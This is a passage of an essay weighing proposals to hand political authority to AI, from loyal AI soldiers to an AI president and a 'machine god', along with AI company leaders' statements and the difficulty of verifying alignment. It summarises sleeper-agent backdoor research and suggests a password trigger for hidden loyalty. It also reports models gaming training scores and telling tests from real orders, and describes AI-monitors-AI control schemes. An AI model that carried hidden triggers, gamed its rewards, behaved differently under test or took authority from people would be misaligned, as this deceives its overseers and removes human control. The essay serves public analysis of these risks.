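If all four are true, giving some power to loyal machines is safer than leaving it all with people. Alexander would still prefer a global pause in AI development, as *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* acknowledges while criticising him on other points. He defends handover for a world that builds such machines anyway.

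People who reject handover often share his fear. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, and taxpayers to pay for them. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers and police, and revenue from data centres could remove the need for taxpayers. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, considers the resulting concentration of power the largest long-run risk.

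People can check a ruler by refusing orders, but this check is unreliable because it works only if enough of them refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared the streets anyway.

For the same reason, AI could remove the check by replacing only part of an army. Suppose seizing a capital takes 10,000 obedient soldiers, and a president can count on only 2,000 in an army of 100,000. With 8,000 robots, he would no longer need the other 98,000 soldiers.

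The evidence on taxes is more mixed. States funded by oil also need little from their taxpayers, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Losing the need for soldiers is therefore probably more dangerous than losing the need for taxpayers.

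A recent attempt to automate officials' work shows that the motive exists, though the technology was not ready. In 2025 Elon Musk's DOGE project cut deeply into the American federal bureaucracy and tried to use language models for many kinds of government work. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, says that the models often did this work very badly. He traces part of the project's appeal to the belief that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme. Anyone who believes this and expects very capable AI soon will see officials who stall as a problem that machines can fix, whereas Alexander would see them as one of the safeguards against tyrants.

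A country could instead divide control of the AI forces among several people. Alexander replies that if a president, the speaker of the legislature and the chiefs of staff all had to approve each order, they could agree to rule together. He also considers giving every voter a digital key and requiring a majority to approve each order, but doubts that any country would do it. An army could hardly fight that way either, because a missile might arrive before the vote was finished.

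### From loyal soldiers to a machine god

Alexander ranks five proposals from weakest to strongest. The first three and the fifth show how far the idea can stretch.

The weakest version gives a country AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. If a president ordered them to arrest the opposition, they would refuse. This reverses the commissioner's veto in the drought city example, because people make the decisions and machines can block some of them. That falls well short of machine rule, but Alexander counts it as a handover because the government would ultimately depend on the machines' values.

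He calls this proposal "Kemalist AI". Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new rulers hanged the prime minister they had deposed. Guardians with the power to refuse any order have to judge for themselves when a government has betrayed the constitution, so they can also refuse lawful orders.

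A coup in a human army is also harder because many people must agree to it, and identical machines would lack this protection. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, each with an 80% chance of going along. If they decide independently, all 20 will go along about once in 87 attempts. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice, so the system would have to refuse about 99% of the time to be as safe as the 20 commanders. Real commanders watch what the others do, which makes them less safe than this figure suggests. A country might also make its AI forces less likely to all choose the same way by buying them from several makers.

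In the second proposal, a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president. Alexander imagines a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and has better judgment than its human rivals. He asks whether a voter who cares about competence and decency could reject it just because it is made of silicon.

If all of that were true, many people probably would vote for the machine. But a real voter would know only how it had behaved so far and what its campaign had told her. She cannot directly observe human candidates' motives either, but she has watched many human presidents and knows roughly how they go wrong, while she has no such record for machines.

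In the third proposal, each citizen has an AI delegate that votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare, but she can always override it. This avoids the familiar problems of corrupt representatives and voters who don't have time to read the bills. The proposal resembles Hidalgo's scheme, in which citizens' personal bots negotiate laws.

The override gives her real control only if she can keep up with the decisions. She would probably let most of them stand unread, like the water commissioner with 600 orders to check in a morning. Predicting how she would vote if she knew more has the same problem as extrapolated volition, because she cannot check the prediction with what she knows now.

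Delegates that run on the same model could also share its faults. Suppose 49% of citizens support a measure and 51% oppose it. If a fault in the model switched one delegate in 50 from opposition to support, the measure would pass by 51% to 49%. This could happen without bribery, and each citizen would see only one vote that she might have cast differently.

Alexander calls the last proposal "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, perhaps by asking it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version. Unlike Bostrom's sovereign, which receives an aim from its makers, this machine would also choose its aim.

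The danger of a coup justifies having the loyal soldiers, but not the machine god. If AI forces reliably protected elections, they would remove the threat that made people vulnerable to their president, and people could go on electing human presidents. Alexander's case for replacing democracy, rather than just guarding it, therefore relies on his view of the state as a service.

That view is most convincing for the parts of government that resemble refuse collection, such as issuing passports. It is less convincing for the state's role in deciding what people owe one another. The state also makes and enforces rules for residents who never wanted its services, and they cannot dismiss it as a household can dismiss a private refuse collector.

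Alexander suspects that people who resist this view want a leader of their own kind to be proud of. Some may, but Mill's fear that people grow passive under a good despot and Pettit's claim that even a kind master dominates apply whatever the ruler's nationality. Alexander also asks why a president, who is meant to be a public servant, should be the only servant people never automate. But a servant keeps taking instructions, and the machine god would stop taking them after the first.

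### What AI companies' leaders have said

In November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether anyone building AI intends to hand authority to it. Mills, citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, reported a consensus among some employees that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any person), and in many cases should. Mills did not name these sources or say how many employees shared the view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

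Mills also cited a slide from several years earlier that had come to light in a lawsuit and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase appeared in brackets in a question about the company's vision for a better world. It could have been a joke or a serious suggestion, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

Mills collected several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei told *The New York Times* that people would want to hand safety-critical decisions over to AI. The same month he told CBS that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide less well than AI.

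Most of this fits the distinction between governing the world and carrying out tasks that he drew in his 25 November post. A car that brakes by itself, for example, is carrying out a task. The economy in the 2024 essay fits less easily, because a system that decides what each person receives is governing. But Amodei offered it as a possibility and did not recommend it.

The post rejected government by AI outright. In the text that NDTV Profit reprints, Amodei says he has written against AI companies seizing power, and that his objection covers a company that seized power and gave it to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, has also disowned the handover view.

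Leaders of rival companies had been just as firm. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating such slogans without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and all these companies compete for customers, so each had a commercial reason to sound trustworthy.

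A handover could happen without anyone endorsing it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture Ball gave at Harvard, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to give the AI systems control. Suppose two companies start out the same size, but one grows by 10% a year instead of 12% because it keeps people in charge. After 30 years its rival is about 70% larger. If most companies respond to that pressure, people may lose control of the economy without having voted on it.

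Amodei also sees a danger here, and has said that people may want limits on AI systems that build their own successors. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Writing code is not governing, but the people who approve the code will find it harder to understand as they do less of the work.

### What a handover would need

A deliberate handover would at least let people set conditions first. Alexander would require people to satisfy themselves that the machine is aligned, but Teslo doubts that they ever could.

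Ordinary testing gives only weak assurance about rare events. Suppose engineers give an AI general 3,000 simulated orders to stage a coup, and it refuses them all. A system that would obey one such order in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of passing the whole test. That estimate assumes that the system treats simulated orders like real ones. If it can tell them apart, a perfect score doesn't show how it would respond to a real order.

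In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Someone who wanted a secretly loyal army could try the same method with a password as the trigger, and ordinary tests would miss the hidden loyalty unless a tester happened to use the password.

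Alexander himself illustrates the difficulty well in his parable *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Slow-witted demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he does neither. They then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength. The demons can conclude from the man's good behaviour only that he dislikes beatings. The parable is consistent with Alexander's support for handover, which is conditional on alignment, but it shows how hard that condition would be to meet.

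Several people who know the technology well think nobody can meet it yet. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that some models learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for it. He thinks none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet. Ball wrote in a September post, quoted in Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), that experts either cannot or soon will not be able to give robust guarantees about the most advanced systems.

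Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers one useful way to see how they work. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects this written reasoning to become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Nobody can verify the loyalty of a president or a machine, so a comparison must count the risk from both. Alexander points out that the defenders of freedom must win every time, because a would-be dictator needs only one win. Suppose each president with an AI army has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent dictator, and a machine ruler has a 20% chance of being secretly misaligned, which would be just as permanent. The society can hand power to a machine immediately, never, or after five presidents, by which time alignment research may have made machines safer.

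| Choice | Chance of permanent tyranny |
|---|---|
| Twenty presidents, no handover | 33% |
| Handover at once | 20% |
| Handover after five presidents, if research has cut the machine's risk to 5% | 14% |
| Handover after five presidents, if research has achieved nothing | 28% |

The machine is ten times as risky as any one president, but safer than 20 presidents in a row. Waiting is safer than an immediate handover if research succeeds, but more dangerous if it fails. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that a person who thinks machines would eventually be the safer rulers can still have a good reason to refuse them now.

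Once machines are in power, people no longer have that choice unless they have kept a way to reverse the handover. Somebody would have to enforce a vote to dismiss an AI president, and if AI soldiers did it, voters would be relying on one set of machines to remove another. When Koenfucius asked Claude about machine rule, Claude named as a model the Roman Cincinnatus, who took absolute power in a crisis, then gave it up and went back to his farm when the crisis ended. A chatbot's answer is not evidence of how a ruling machine would behave. The example also depends on Rome having had consuls and a senate ready to govern again when Cincinnatus left.

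People would also need to agree on what the machines should be loyal to. In 1850 the American Constitution required free states to give up people who had escaped from slavery. Some northern officials, jurors and neighbours obstructed their return. An AI police force perfectly loyal to the Constitution would have sent every fugitive back.

AI soldiers loyal to a constitution may not stop a dictator who changes it. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, by the two-thirds majority that constitutional changes required. But the government had kept the Communist members out, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. AI soldiers would have had to decide whether the vote was valid. They might have served Hitler if they followed the letter of the law, but if they relied on their own sense of what democracy requires, they would have decided who governed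 Germany.

Companies currently decide what values to train into their models. Anthropic even calls the document that sets out Claude's values a constitution. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher about to join Harvard's school of government, worries that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker. In Shapira's interview with him, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he says he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. His position is unusual, and it is easier to hold if one is relatively unworried, as he is, about AI causing human extinction. But he identifies a real gap in the case for handover, because better alignment techniques would make a machine more faithful to whoever set its aims without making those aims more acceptable to everyone else.

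Teslo asks how most of humanity would give its consent. The voters of one country could perhaps choose a machine president for themselves, but a singleton would also rule billions of people who had never voted in that country. Other critics say that the public never agreed to the attempt to build such machines. In their view, a company that promises democratic control over how people use superintelligence has already made the most important decision, to try to build it, without the public's agreement.

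### The case for keeping people in charge

One can argue for lasting human control without claiming that people govern well. A society that gives power to a superintelligence may never be able to take it back, and it would be making that choice when it knew least about such machines. If it waits, it can still give up power later, when it knows more. Even someone who finds Alexander's machine president attractive therefore has a reason to wait.

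OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 under Altman and Brockman's names, proposes more than a delay. It argues that AI should maximise people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same reason would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people cannot direct a machine if they cannot follow what it is doing, however kindly it treats them. A binding limit would also answer Amodei's complaint about slogans, because companies would have to change what they build.

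Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, has suggested that people might stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and by keeping the trustworthy ones far enough ahead that the others never became dangerous. The monitors would only enforce decisions made by people. But Barak thinks this would fail on the industry's current path, because AI capabilities are improving faster than the means of control. The plan would require limiting how fast AI improves, and he has no good method for doing that.

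Any such limit has to apply to everyone, because if one company or country stops at the limit and another does not, the second may gain the power that the first gave up. So somebody must be able to inspect every large developer and stop those that go too far. In *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, an unsympathetic account of a lecture by Ball, the student magazine The Harvard Salient says that his remedies included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine objects that this could create a government-run monopoly. If it did, the few people in charge would be in the position that Ball himself warned about, with great power and little need for anyone's cooperation.

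The main difficulty with human control of a superintelligence is that people cannot all exercise it at once, and those who do could become the tyrants that Alexander fears. Courts, elections and rival agencies could restrain them, as they restrain governments now, but they work partly because officials and soldiers refuse to help a ruler who ignores these restraints.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing power to AI, but he does not think its opponents have a plan for avoiding it. In *AI #197* he writes that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." He expects strong pressure to hand over power once a superintelligence exists, and every alternative he knows of looks even worse to him. He concludes that people who have no good plan for even an aligned superintelligence should stop trying to build one.

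A ban would also need inspectors and penalties, and some government might cheat. But as long as training a superintelligence requires large data centres, inspectors could look for those, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. They would not have to judge the loyalty of a machine cleverer than themselves. If the inspectors were corrupt, they would not already control a superintelligence.
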